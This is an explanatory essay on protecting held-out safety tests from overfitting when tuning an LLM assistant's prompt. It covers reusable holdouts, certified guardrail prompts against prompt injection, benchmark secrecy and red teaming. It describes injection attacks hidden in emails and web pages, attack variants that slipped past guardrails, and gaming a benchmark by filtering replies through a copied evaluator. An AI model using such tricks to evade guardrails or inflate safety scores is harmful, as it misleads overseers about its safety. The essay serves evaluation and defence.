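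The team can avoid the correction by using the development set to choose its favourite and testing only that one, which brings the requirement back to 299. Testing all 20 makes more sense when the development set can't distinguish between them, as with the two prompts that tied on the visible cases in Ji's experiment.

### What happens when the team reads the failures?

Suppose the bank runs 299 held-out cases and two fail. The observed rate of 0.7% is a valid estimate, but the prompt has not met the standard. If the team reads the two failures and adds rules to the prompt to fix them, the set becomes development data, and a rerun with no failures is no longer evidence that the true rate is below 1%. Bank A, for example, would find about 15 failures among 299 held-out cases, and patching them would lower its true failure rate only from 4.9% to about 4.8%.

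The team can still learn from the failures, but then it needs new cases for its next evaluation. Hiding the text of the failed cases is not enough to keep a set valid. If a tester tells the developers that both failures involved pensions, they know what to patch.

### The reusable holdout

A computer program can stand between the developers and the held-out data and decide how much to tell them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, in *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, describe one called Thresholdout. The analyst has full access to a training set, which plays the part of the development set, and asks about averages such as a model's accuracy. For each question, Thresholdout does the following:

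1. It calculates the average on both the training set and the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold is slightly random too. The noise provides differential privacy, meaning that replacing any one held-out case would barely change the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore can't learn enough about particular cases to fit a model to them. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as few of them use any of the budget.

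Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the problem on artificial data. They generated 20,000 data points with 10,000 attributes each, labeled them at random, and split them equally between a training set and a held-out set. Because the labels were random, no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the best 500 into a classifier. With ordinary reuse of the held-out set, the classifier scored over 63% on both sets but did no better than guessing on fresh data.

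With Thresholdout, the same procedure no longer overfitted to the held-out set. In a second experiment, 20 attributes had a weak but real connection with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. But Dwork and colleagues used less noise than their proof requires, so the experiments show that the method can work in practice but do not confirm the formal guarantee at those settings.

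The bank would have trouble using Thresholdout. The threshold in the experiments was four percentage points, so if the assistant passed every development case but failed 3% of the held-out ones, the program would usually report a failure rate of zero. If it failed 6% of the held-out cases, each question would use some of the budget. A team that patches every visible failure always has a failure rate of zero on the development cases, so it would use the budget quickly until its prompt improved on new cases.

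### The Ladder

A leaderboard only has to show the best score so far, so it needs less information than Thresholdout provides. Blum and Hardt's algorithm in *The Ladder* compares each new submission's score with the previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set step, the algorithm releases it, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Suppose the bank's best prompt fails 5% of a large held-out set, and the step is one percentage point. A version that fails 4.4% and one that fails 9% both get the answer "5%", while one that fails 3.2% gets "3%". The team never sees small chance differences, so it can't use them to guide its edits. The team can also receive at most five improved scores before reaching zero, however many versions it submits.

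With k submissions and n test cases, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows far more slowly with the number of submissions than an ordinary leaderboard's error, which is on the order of √(k/n). But the guarantee is of little use to a small team. By the paper's formula, a team making 50 submissions with a one-point step would need several million test cases to ensure that the reported score was within two points of the true score.

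Blum and Hardt also propose a version of the Ladder that needs no preset step size. It releases a new score if the improvement is larger than its standard error, which is roughly a test at the 15% significance level. They tested it against an attack that combines random submissions that happened to score well, much like the later attack on ImageNet. When submissions were scored against 4,000 random labels, the ordinary scoring method soon reported results far better than guessing, while the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance.

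They then used the Ladder to recalculate the rankings of a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams. Only a few places in the top ten changed. Because there had been little overfitting in that contest, the result shows that the Ladder largely preserves rankings that are already accurate, but doesn't show whether it would have corrected rankings distorted by overfitting.

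The protection weakens when developers see several scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that a model can then set a record in many ways, and each record reveals information. They attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each, using up to 32,768 submissions. When the attacker saw only new records for the overall score, in 49% of trials it ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data. When it saw separate scores for every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all criteria, this happened in 95% of trials.

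Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development runs into this problem. Their theory is also fairly reassuring for only two criteria, such as forbidden advice and over-blocking. Still, the bank would reveal less about the test set by combining the two into a single verdict than by publishing a failure rate for every category of request.

### Returning only a decision

A team can limit the feedback further by hiding the scores. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes REUSE, a method for AI systems that revise themselves. REUSE compares a new version with the current one on a fixed set of cases and returns only whether to adopt the new version.

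For tests that a system can only pass or fail, REUSE counts the cases on which the two versions differ. If the new version is no better, it should win at most half of these on average, so the program calculates the probability of its winning so many by luck. Adoption requires this probability to be below a limit, which gets stricter with every round because the number of possible histories grows. With one new version per round, the limit in round t after p adoptions is

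α / (t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)),

where α is the accepted risk of ever adopting a version that isn't better, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to distribute p adoptions over the earlier rounds. REUSE spends part of this limit on the decision and the rest on estimating the total improvement.

Suppose the bank accepts a 5% risk and divides each limit equally between the two purposes. In the first round, a new prompt must fix at least eight held-out failures without causing new ones. If the first nine attempts are rejected, the tenth must fix 14. A bank with 200 held-out cases and ten failures could therefore prove at most one improvement, because no more than two failures would then be left to fix.

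Sun and colleagues also tried REUSE on a task with much more data. A language model spent 200 rounds revising a program that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land, with 2,000 or 10,000 reusable test cases. Up to 20.7% of the changes adopted under other methods were not real improvements, while REUSE adopted no such changes, and its final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternatives. The method allows for changes to prompts, but this experiment changed classification software, so it supports using REUSE on prompts only by analogy. The guarantee also covers only improvement over the previous version, so a prompt that meets it can still fail far too often.

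### CPS: certifying a fixed pool of prompts

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It presents a method for editing the prompts of safety guardrails without changing any weights. Each guardrail is a language model that reads a text and answers "block" or "allow". The developer limits the share of attacks the guardrail may miss, and the method looks for a prompt that stays within that limit while blocking as few harmless texts as possible. An automated program does the editing, so the results apply to human engineers by analogy.

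Jawad and colleagues randomly split each collection of labelled examples into 20% for writing prompts, 60% for certifying them and 20% for a final test. Their simpler method, CPS (Certified Prompt Search), has four steps:

1. Draw 20 random samples from the training examples, and run GEPA, the optimizer from the earlier experiments, on each. This gives 20 prompts.
2. Count how many of the certification attacks each prompt misses, and calculate an upper bound on its true miss rate.
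3. Keep the prompts whose bound is no higher than the target.
4. Of those, choose the one that allows the most harmless certification examples.

If no prompt survives the third step, CPS returns nothing.

The upper bound in the second step is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which extends the rule for zero failures to any number. If a prompt misses k of m attacks, the bound is the miss rate p at which k or fewer misses would have probability β:

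P(at most k misses in m attacks, with miss rate p) = β.

When k is zero, the left side is (1 − p)ᵐ, as in the calculation that gave 299 cases. Jawad and colleagues accepted a 10% risk of certifying a bad prompt, so β is 0.5% after the Bonferroni correction for 20 prompts.

The smaller the certification set, the lower the miss rate a prompt needs to pass. BIPIA, a collection of texts such as emails and web pages, some with hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, provided 903 attacks for certification. With a target miss rate of 10%, a prompt could miss up to 67 of them (7.4%) and still be certified. Deepset, which contains direct attacks typed by users, provided only 149, so a prompt could miss at most five (3.4%) to earn the same certificate.

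### CRISP: rewriting prompts in rounds

CPS can only certify prompts that are already in its pool. The second method, CRISP, uses the result of each certification attempt to write better ones. It starts from a short handwritten prompt and runs for 20 rounds with up to two rewrites in each:

- It takes the certified prompt that allows the most harmless training examples, and asks a language model to make it less restrictive. The model sees up to three harmless texts that the prompt blocked and three attacks that it caught.
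- It takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest training attacks, and asks for a stricter version. The model sees up to three missed attacks and three harmless texts that the prompt allowed.

All these examples come from the training set, and the instructions ask for a short prompt to avoid overfitting. CRISP learns about the held-out attacks only through a procedure called Guess-and-Check, which resembles Thresholdout but doesn't add noise:

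1. **Guess.** Calculate the Clopper-Pearson bound from the training attacks. If it is above the target, reject the prompt without looking at the held-out attacks.
2. **Check.** Otherwise calculate the bound from the held-out attacks. If it is lower than the training bound, return the training bound. CRISP learns only that the check succeeded.
3. **Round.** If the check fails, return a rounded version of the held-out miss rate plus a safety margin, and record a failure. If no rounding step would be safe, end the search.

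Suppose the first BIPIA prompt misses 30 of the 301 training attacks, which gives a training bound of about 13.6%. If it also misses 99 of the 903 held-out attacks, the held-out bound is about 13.0%, so the check succeeds and Guess-and-Check returns 13.6%, which meets a target of 20%. If the prompt instead misses 135 held-out attacks, the held-out bound is about 17% and the check fails. By the formulas in the paper, no rounding step would then be safe with so few cases, so detecting the overfitted prompt would end the search.

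Every check also makes the next one stricter, for the same reason as in REUSE. Jawad and colleagues prove that the risks assigned to all possible histories of checks add up to no more than 10%. Deepset has only 58 training attacks, so after four checks, even a prompt that misses none of them has a training bound above 10%. With a 10% target, CRISP then can't certify anything in the remaining rounds.

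CRISP uses the harmless held-out examples only after the search, to choose among the certified prompts, so the search has not tuned any prompt to them.

### Did the certified prompts meet their targets?

No certified prompt missed more attacks on the final test than its target allowed. For attacks that try to hijack a model, Jawad and colleagues tested 12 settings, which combined two guardrail models, two collections and three targets. CRISP found a certifiable prompt in all 12 settings, while CPS found none in four of them. Both methods also met a 30% target on two other tasks, blocking replies that leaked a confidential system prompt and blocking replies that leaked private personal data.

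The results for BIPIA show what this cost in over-blocking:

| Guardrail model | Target for missed attacks | CPS: attacks missed | CPS: harmless texts blocked | CRISP: attacks missed | CRISP: harmless texts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 6% | 16% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% | 12% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 12% | 20% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 10% | none certified | none certified | 1% | 22% |
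| GPT-5.4 mini | 20% | none certified | none certified | 14% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 17% | 14% | 18% | 11% |

The handwritten starting prompt blocked fewer harmless texts than any of these but missed many attacks. It blocked 10% of harmless texts and missed 60% of attacks with GPT-4o mini, and blocked 7% and missed 38% with GPT-5.4 mini. CRISP's success in all 12 settings also looks less impressive in the first row, where it blocked 42% of harmless texts to meet a target that CPS met while blocking 16%. CRISP blocked fewer harmless messages on Deepset. With GPT-5.4 mini and a 10% target, it blocked 6% of them and missed 4% of attacks.

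The certificate covers only missed attacks. The guarantee for over-blocking is weaker because it only compares the chosen prompt with the other certified prompts. With 20 prompts and BIPIA's 897 harmless certification examples, the chosen prompt's over-blocking rate is at most about 12 percentage points above the lowest rate among the certified prompts, at 90% confidence. This guarantee doesn't help if all the certified prompts block too much.

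One successful final test might be luck, so Jawad and colleagues shuffled and split the BIPIA examples 50 times and ran CRISP on each split with GPT-4o mini. With a 20% target, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 splits, and all 49 prompts met the target on the test data. With a 30% target, it certified a prompt in all 50 splits, and all 50 met the target. Both results exceeded the method's guarantee of at least 90%. The prompts missed an average of 9% and 15% of attacks, respectively, about half of what the targets allowed, so the method was conservative. The 50 splits shared many of the same examples, so they are weaker evidence than 50 separate collections would be.

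Most of the benefit came in the early rounds. In one run with GPT-5.4 mini and a 20% target, over-blocking on the test set fell from 50% after one round to 17% after ten, then stayed there for another 30 rounds.

The experiments do not measure how much overfitting the restrictions prevented, because they did not include a version of CRISP with unrestricted access to the held-out attacks. Ordinary optimizers with no guarantee also missed fewer than 30% of attacks on both leak-detection tasks. On those tasks, the certificate gave developers more reason to trust a prompt without necessarily improving the prompt itself.

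### When does a certificate stop applying?

The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the certification attacks. If attackers change their methods, or the provider updates the guardrail model, the certificate no longer holds. If a bank certified a prompt on test messages written by its staff, the guarantee would cover only messages like those.

The guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who keep trying. Jawad and colleagues made up to 100 variants of each of 30 BIPIA attacks, for instance by scrambling letters or adding harmless padding, and counted an attack as successful if any variant got through. By the hundredth variant, 80% of the attacks had succeeded against GEPA's prompt, compared with at most 7% against CRISP's prompt for the 10% target. This is encouraging, but some of the resistance may come from blocking so much. The guardrail model was GPT-4o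 mini, and with that model CRISP's 10% prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts in the main experiment.

Certification also takes many labelled examples, and the targets here were much looser than the bank's. At the same accepted risk, CPS could certify a miss rate below 1% only if the prompt missed at most one of BIPIA's 903 attacks. The methods also assume that a guardrail always gives the same answer to the same text. Jawad and colleagues set the temperature to zero for this reason, though Larsen found that safety verdicts can vary even then.

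### Reused test data in medical AI

Medical AI developers also have strong reasons to reuse test data, because a new test set requires patients' records or scans and often experts to label them. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied how a developer could get a series of updates approved using the same test data. Several of these researchers worked at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. In their scheme, the developer learns only whether each update is approved.

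Even this much feedback can mislead. Feng and colleagues simulated a developer who tried to overfit to 100 test cases over 50 updates. The first model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. When they tested each update as though it were the only one, with a 10% risk of error, they approved at least one worse model in 75% of the simulations. By the end, AUC (the same kind of score as the AUROC described earlier) appeared to have improved by at least 0.02 on the test, but the true score had fallen by 0.025 on average.

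A Bonferroni correction limits the risk of approving a bad update by chance, but it also rejects many good ones. If a developer submits 15 updates and each is approved or rejected, the developer's choices could lead to 32,767 different tests, and the correction divides the accepted risk among all of them. Feng and colleagues instead transfer an approved update's share of the risk to later updates. They also correct less when updates are similar to each other or to a plan the developer filed in advance. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly good updates, the Bonferroni correction approved two updates on average, and their best method approved 5.5.

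That method, the one with the advance plan, suits a hospital that regularly retrains a model on new patients. The bank would find it harder to use because its team doesn't know what rules it will write until it has seen some failures.

The FDA itself relies more on controlling access than on statistical corrections. FDA's *Computer-assisted detection devices applied to radiology images and radiology device data* (2022) covers software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans. This guidance, which is not binding, warns that an algorithm can become tuned to a test set that its developers use repeatedly, and it discourages reuse. For companies that reuse data anyway, the FDA recommends that they:

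- draw the test cases at random from a larger collection that grows over time;
- set a small, fixed limit on how often they use each case;
- keep the cases and individual results from everyone outside the assessment team, especially the algorithm's developers;
- log every use of the data, with the person, the test conditions and the results.

The log should include results that the company never sent to the regulator. The guidance gives no number for the limit on reuse and does not report how well these controls have worked, so it shows what a regulator considers prudent, but not what prevents overfitting.

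The FDA also asks companies to report results separately for reused cases and new ones. The bank could do the same by adding 300 new requests to 300 old ones. If its assistant failed on three of the old requests and 15 of the new ones, the failure rates would be 1% and 5%, but the combined rate of 3% would not show the difference. If both groups came from the same source, a gap that large would be unlikely to arise by chance, and the team should suspect that it had fitted its prompt to the old requests.

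## When should safety tests be replaced, and who should write the new ones?

A held-out set can go out of date even if no developer has seen it. It measures how the assistant handles the requests staff had in mind when they wrote the cases. Since then, customers may have started asking about other things, the bank may have changed its rules, and attackers may have learned new tricks.

Suppose the bank launches a pension product, and by autumn a fifth of all requests for investment advice are about pensions. The assistant gives forbidden advice in response to 10% of these requests and 1% of the others. Its true failure rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%, but a held-out set from the spring has no pension questions, so it still shows 1%.

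A change of policy can make the expected results of old tests wrong. If the bank decides to let the assistant recommend the bank's own savings accounts, a test that requires a refusal will fail a correct answer. Staff can keep that test but have to correct its expected result. A new version of the underlying model is a reason to rerun the tests. It is a reason to replace them only if the provider may have trained on them.

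### New wordings, new scenarios and new kinds of failure

If the 62-year-old customer asks in slang whether to move his savings into the technology fund, only the wording is new. A customer who asks whether to sell an inherited flat and buy shares is a new scenario. An assistant that refused to recommend a fund but then offered to fill in the customer's application for one would be showing a new kind of failure.

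| Source of new cases | New wordings | New scenarios | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of old cases | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Reserve cases written to the same brief | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Recent customers' messages | Yes | Yes | The common ones |
| Red teaming | Yes | Yes | Yes, its main purpose |

Paraphrases are easy to write but add little evidence. If the team writes 20 wordings of each of 50 requests, it has 1,000 tests. But if rewording never changes the result, a run with no failures gives only as much evidence as 50 tests, and the upper limit on the true failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of padding among the ways a benchmark can mislead, and recommends reporting how many original requests and templates the prompts came from.

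Customers' messages are the best source for estimating the failure rate. Ghosh and colleagues thought it almost impossible to use recorded conversations in a public benchmark, because of users' privacy and the nature of the prompts. The bank could do this more easily because it holds its own transcripts, though it would still need to protect customers' details.

### AILuminate's practice and official prompts

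AILuminate, the benchmark that Ghosh and colleagues describe, tests general-purpose chatbots on 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to specialized advice. MLCommons, the industry association that runs it, has 12,000 practice prompts and 12,000 hidden official prompts per language. Three suppliers wrote the first English prompts in roughly equal numbers, and MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool. It also has reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

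Because of the random draw, the two sets should be equally hard on average, like the public and private parts of a Kaggle test set. If a company tunes its system on the practice prompts, the system's failure rate on the official set minus its rate on the practice set estimates how much it overfitted. The sets are large enough that a system with a true failure rate of 1% on both would show a gap of more than 0.25 percentage points by chance only about one time in 20.

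Neither Ghosh and colleagues nor MLCommons' documentation gives practice and official scores for the same system. Comparing the two would give unusually good evidence about overfitting to safety tests, though companies may have changed their models' weights as well as their prompts. The grading could also create a small gap between the scores. MLCommons trained its evaluator, a group of language models that judge the replies, partly on responses to practice prompts, so it may grade those more accurately.

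The bank has to write its own tests because it can't rely on the AILuminate grade of the model it uses. Under the benchmark's rules, a tested system with a new system prompt counts as untested. The standard also accepts financial advice that comes with a disclaimer, but the bank's policy forbids such advice even with one.

### What could leak through the practice tests?

MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes four versions of the benchmark:

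| Test | Prompts | Evaluator | Publishable results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demo | 1,200 | Open | No |
| Offline practice | 12,000 | Open | No |
| Online practice | 12,000 | MLCommons' private evaluator | No |
| Official | 12,000, confidential | MLCommons' private evaluator | Yes |

The online practice test draws on about 50% of the full prompt set. This probably means the practice half of all 24,000 prompts, which fits the 12,000 prompts available under the practice licence, but it could mean that developers see half of the hidden prompts. The documentation also calls the demo prompts a sample of the official test, whereas Ghosh and colleagues say the public sample comes from the practice set.

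If the online practice test contains no official prompts, it mainly shows developers how the private evaluator grades. MLCommons keeps the evaluator's exact models and the rule for combining their verdicts secret. A developer with a copy of the evaluator could use it to filter its own system's replies, and the system could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. Thousands of verdicts from the practice test might help a developer build an imitation of the evaluator.

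MLCommons has several rules that limit overfitting to its safety benchmark. Developers can't run the benchmark on demand, and the licence forbids training on the sample prompts. MLCommons also discourages techniques that raise the score without a matching improvement in safety, and it can permanently ban a system for breaking its rules. But it relies partly on developers' own declarations to check compliance.

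A ban on training also doesn't clearly prohibit a company from using the practice set to edit its system prompt. MLCommons recommends the offline version for repeated in-house work on a system, which is a reasonable use of a development set as long as companies get only a few attempts at the official test.

### Replacing prompts when measurements call for it

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) examined 26 benchmarks for 57 possible failure modes and scored the precautions against them. MLCommons reports that the median score for longevity, or how well a benchmark stays useful over time, was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons calls the framework independent, but an early version of its questionnaire appeared in Ghosh and colleagues' own paper, where people who had worked on AILuminate confirmed the answers. The questionnaire records which precautions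 a benchmark has adopted, so a high score does not show that they worked.

In April 2026, MLCommons published a plan to replace AILuminate's prompts continuously. Measurements of each prompt will trigger its replacement, instead of a fixed date. MLCommons gives three examples of warning signs:

- the prompt no longer distinguishes safer systems from less safe ones;
- nearly every system passes it;
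- its results have begun to match those of another prompt, so that one of the two is redundant.

The plan uses item response theory, which exam boards use to analyse questions. In a common version, the probability that a system passes a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the safety of the system, b is the difficulty of the prompt and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer systems from less safe ones. The information a prompt provides about θ is a²P(1 − P). With the same a, a prompt that a system passes 99% of the time provides only about 4% as much information as one it passes half the time.

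This is a good reason to replace easy prompts in a benchmark that compares systems, but a poor one in a suite that estimates how often customers will see a failure. Suppose the assistant fails 20 of 1,000 representative requests, or 2%. The bank then replaces 500 requests that every version has passed with harder ones, and the assistant fails 30 of those. The measured failure rate rises to 5%, although the assistant still fails 2% of customers' requests.

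MLCommons plans to recheck the balance of the whole prompt set after every change, including its coverage of the 12 hazards, its range of difficulty and its variety of language. It will use any gaps to decide what the next prompts should cover. This could keep the set from getting steadily harder, but it doesn't make each kind of prompt as common in the test as it is in real use.

New prompts also vary in quality. For the first version, 15 volunteers each checked 30 to 50 prompts for realism, for a total of at most 750 prompts across four languages. MLCommons now wants to track how much of the set qualified people have reviewed, and to send cases the evaluator flags as ambiguous to human reviewers. It cites research that attributes 44% to 61% of the variance in safety measurements to disagreement between evaluators over particular items.

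The plan expands the group of prompt writers from contractors to include MLCommons staff, volunteers from member organizations, vetted members of the public and hired specialists. A wider range of writers should produce more varied prompts, but more people will know some of the hidden ones. People from Google and Meta helped build AILuminate, which tests those companies' models. MLCommons will record who wrote each prompt, so it could check whether a company's models do better on prompts written by its own employees. In April MLCommons was still building the first parts of the system, so the plan describes only what it intends to do.

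### How can scores from different sets be compared?

If the bank's assistant fails 2% of the spring set and 4% of the autumn set, it may have become less safe, or the autumn cases may be harder. Exam boards deal with this problem by putting some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both versions of an exam.

Suppose both sets contain the same 200 anchors. If the assistant still fails 2% of them in autumn, the new cases are probably harder. If it now fails 4% of the anchors as well, the assistant has probably got worse. But with only 200 anchors, that is the difference between four failures and eight, which could easily be chance. The bank would need about 1,100 anchors for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 2% to 4%, assuming results in the two seasons are unrelated. It would need fewer if the same anchors tended to fail both times.

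Anchors can also mislead if developers have fitted the prompt to them. The assistant will then do better on the anchors than on the new cases, just as it would if the new cases were harder. To tell which explanation is right, the bank can keep a prompt from before anyone had results on the anchors and run it on both groups. If the assistant with the old prompt also fails a larger share of the new cases than of the anchors, the new cases are harder.

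AILuminate's grades partly address the problem by comparing each system with a reference. MLCommons sets the reference at the worse score of the two safest models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. If a system fails 1% of the time and the reference fails 2%, the ratio is 0.5 and the system earns "Very Good". If harder prompts double both rates, the ratio and the grade stay the same. The top grade, "Excellent", requires a failure rate of at most 0.1%, or 12 of 12,000 responses, so a system could lose it when the prompts get harder. The reference also changes as better small models appear, so the same grade may stand for different failure rates in different years.

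### Who should look for new failures?

Red teaming is a search by people or models for inputs that make a system fail. It matters because fixed tests underestimate how often attackers succeed when they adapt to a defence. Ghosh and colleagues expect that an expert who adapts to a particular system would get substantially more unsafe replies than their benchmark does. In preliminary work, they found that attacks that succeed against one system often work less well against another, so a borrowed collection of attacks may miss weaknesses in the bank's system.

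Zhou proposes red teaming in two stages. Testers first explore freely, then turn selected failures into repeatable tests. Zhou also wants organizations to assign testing responsibilities clearly, for instance by separating developers from independent validators. Zhou illustrates the framework with one case study but doesn't measure whether independent testers find more failures.

There is a good argument for having someone other than the prompt's developer write the new tests. A developer who wrote a broad rule against recommending investments is likely to test it on the situations that inspired it, while someone who handles customers' complaints will think of other situations. The testers can read the system prompt to look for gaps, as long as they don't also edit it.

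Testers can catch prompt edits that fix only the cases developers have seen by writing several versions of each failure and withholding some of them. Suppose they write ten requests that lead the assistant to wrongly fill in an application form, and give the developers three. If the revised prompt passes those three but fails five of the other seven, the fix was too narrow. Lee and Kahng's tool for expanding test sets also checked an edit on similar cases, but the developer could see them.

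A report that the red team found nothing means little without a record of how hard the team looked. The record should include the number of attempts, the time spent, who took part, which kinds of failure they looked for and why they stopped. Otherwise a team could report no failures just because it spent less time looking.

Testers who find 12 kinds of failure on the first day, five on the second and two on the third may have run out of ideas while many failures remain. Comparing the findings of two teams that work separately can give a better estimate of how many are left. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. If every kind is equally easy to find and the teams search independently, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five remain. If only three kinds appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 100,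 with 68 still to find. Teams with similar training will tend to find the same failures, which makes the estimate too low.

These numbers help a bank decide whether to keep searching but, as with other debug testing, they don't give the failure rate for customers.

### How much of a test should stay secret?

Keeping a test secret protects it from overfitting, but it also prevents outsiders from finding the test's mistakes. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private, including its questions, answers and scoring rules. They would make its design public, meaning what the benchmark is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does.

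They point to the SAT, the American university admissions test, whose organizers keep current questions secret but publish the specifications and studies of how well scores predict students' later grades. NIST tests face recognition software on hidden images, often keeps them secret afterwards, and publicly reports errors, including how they differ between demographic groups.

Truong and colleagues also draw on economic models of incentives. In one, an employer judges workers on several measures but doesn't reveal how much each will count, so cautious workers spread their effort. Similarly, a bank team that doesn't know whether the next set of tests will focus on pensions or funds has reason to prepare for both. The models' results vary with their assumptions, and Truong and colleagues did not test whether hiding the content of tests reduces overfitting in practice.

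Supporters of full openness argue that any hidden part of a test can conceal bias and favours people with special access. They would deal with leaks by continually adding new tests. Supporters of full secrecy think openness encourages gaming, and they value reliable scores over reproducibility. Secrecy is harder to accept when whoever runs the tests has a conflict of interest. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private benchmarks and also supplies training data to AI companies.

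MLCommons takes roughly the middle position, with an open method and private prompts. But it also hides the evaluator, which Ghosh and colleagues consider the largest source of error in their scores, so outsiders can't examine that error case by case. The bank can solve this more easily by letting internal auditors read the hidden cases and check the grading without showing the cases to the developers.

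Testing a model through an API, the online connection that software uses to reach it, also exposes hidden tests. Every call sends the complete test input to the provider, which may store it and later use it for training. Truong and colleagues therefore say that a hidden set needs active maintenance, through rotation, newly generated items or limits on exposure.

MLCommons has agreements with providers that let it send thousands of harmful prompts without triggering their abuse detection. It does not say that these agreements stop providers from keeping the prompts, and an approved channel may also show providers which traffic is a test. NIST (2026) has started a programme that avoids some of these problems by testing volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, but the three initial tasks it lists are all in image analysis. The bank can't move its provider's model into such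 an environment, so it should ask for a contract that forbids the provider from storing its tests or training on them, and it should run its hidden tests sparingly.

### What official guidance says

The clearest official advice on held-out tests is in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance tells evaluators who revise prompts to use different data from the data behind their reported results, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests three separate sets:

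- two to five cases for exploring by hand;
- 70% to 80% of the cases for tuning prompts and settings;
- 20% to 30% for the final evaluation, which evaluators should not look at while tuning.

Evaluators should also record every change, the reason for it and its effect, as well as the settings they discarded. These rules apply whether a person or an optimizer revises the prompt.

The guidance is mainly for outside evaluators who want to find out what a model can do. It excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards, so it applies to the bank's safety suite only by analogy. The reason for separating the sets is the same, but the suggested percentages would leave only 40 to 60 of the bank's 200 original prompts for the final evaluation, which is too few. Even a clean run on 60 would show only that the true failure rate is below about 5%. The guidance acknowledges that the number of cases matters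 more than the percentage, but it does not set a schedule for replacing them.

It builds on voluntary American guidelines for benchmark tests, which also address companies that develop or deploy AI. NIST accepted comments on a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until 31 March 2026.

### A rotation schedule for the bank

Suppose the bank wants to show every quarter, with 95% confidence, that its assistant fails on fewer than 1% of requests for investment advice. As before, that takes 299 fresh cases without a failure. The bank could keep 900 hidden cases in three batches of 300 and replace one batch each quarter:

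| Quarter | Batches carried over | New batches | Batch retired at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B, C | A |
| 2 | B, C | D | B |
| 3 | C, D | E | C |
| 4 | D, E | F | D |

The new batch tests the prompt on cases developers haven't tuned it to pass, and the 600 older cases allow comparison with earlier results. Staff who don't edit the prompt collect each batch from recent customer messages, remove personal details and check the expected results against current policy. Developers learn only whether the prompt passed, because more detailed feedback would make it easier to overfit the prompt to the cases, which would then need replacing sooner.

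In the third quarter, the assistant might fail three of the 600 older cases (0.5%) and nine of the 300 new ones (3%). It has missed the target. If both groups were equally hard for it, at least nine of the 12 failures would fall in the new batch only about four times in 1,000. The bank now runs the prompt it archived before the first quarter:

- If the archived prompt fails 4% of both groups, the cases are about equally hard. The edits removed most failures from the old cases but only a quarter from the new ones, so the team has probably overfitted. As the developers were not supposed to see the cases, the bank should look for a leak.
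- If it fails 2% of the old cases and 12% of the new ones, the new cases are harder. The edits removed three-quarters of the failures in both groups, so they seem to generalize.

In either case, developers may need to read the nine failures straight away, since waiting until the bank retires the batch would leave customers exposed to them. The bank then needs another 300 cases to test the revised prompt, so it should keep at least one spare batch. It should also replace cases early if they leak, and add new ones when it launches a product, changes a policy or discovers a new kind of failure.

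Staff should otherwise retire batches of test cases by date, regardless of results. Retiring only the cases that the assistant passes would make the remaining set harder, and retiring only the ones it fails would make the set easier.

Retired cases join the regression suite, where developers can read them and rerun them after every edit. The suite would grow from the original 200 prompts to 1,400 in a year. If it becomes too large to run in full, the bank can keep every case that any version has failed and a random sample of the rest. After the first quarter, the schedule requires 1,200 new cases a year, not counting spares. Selecting, editing and reviewing them would take 200 hours a year, at ten minutes per case.
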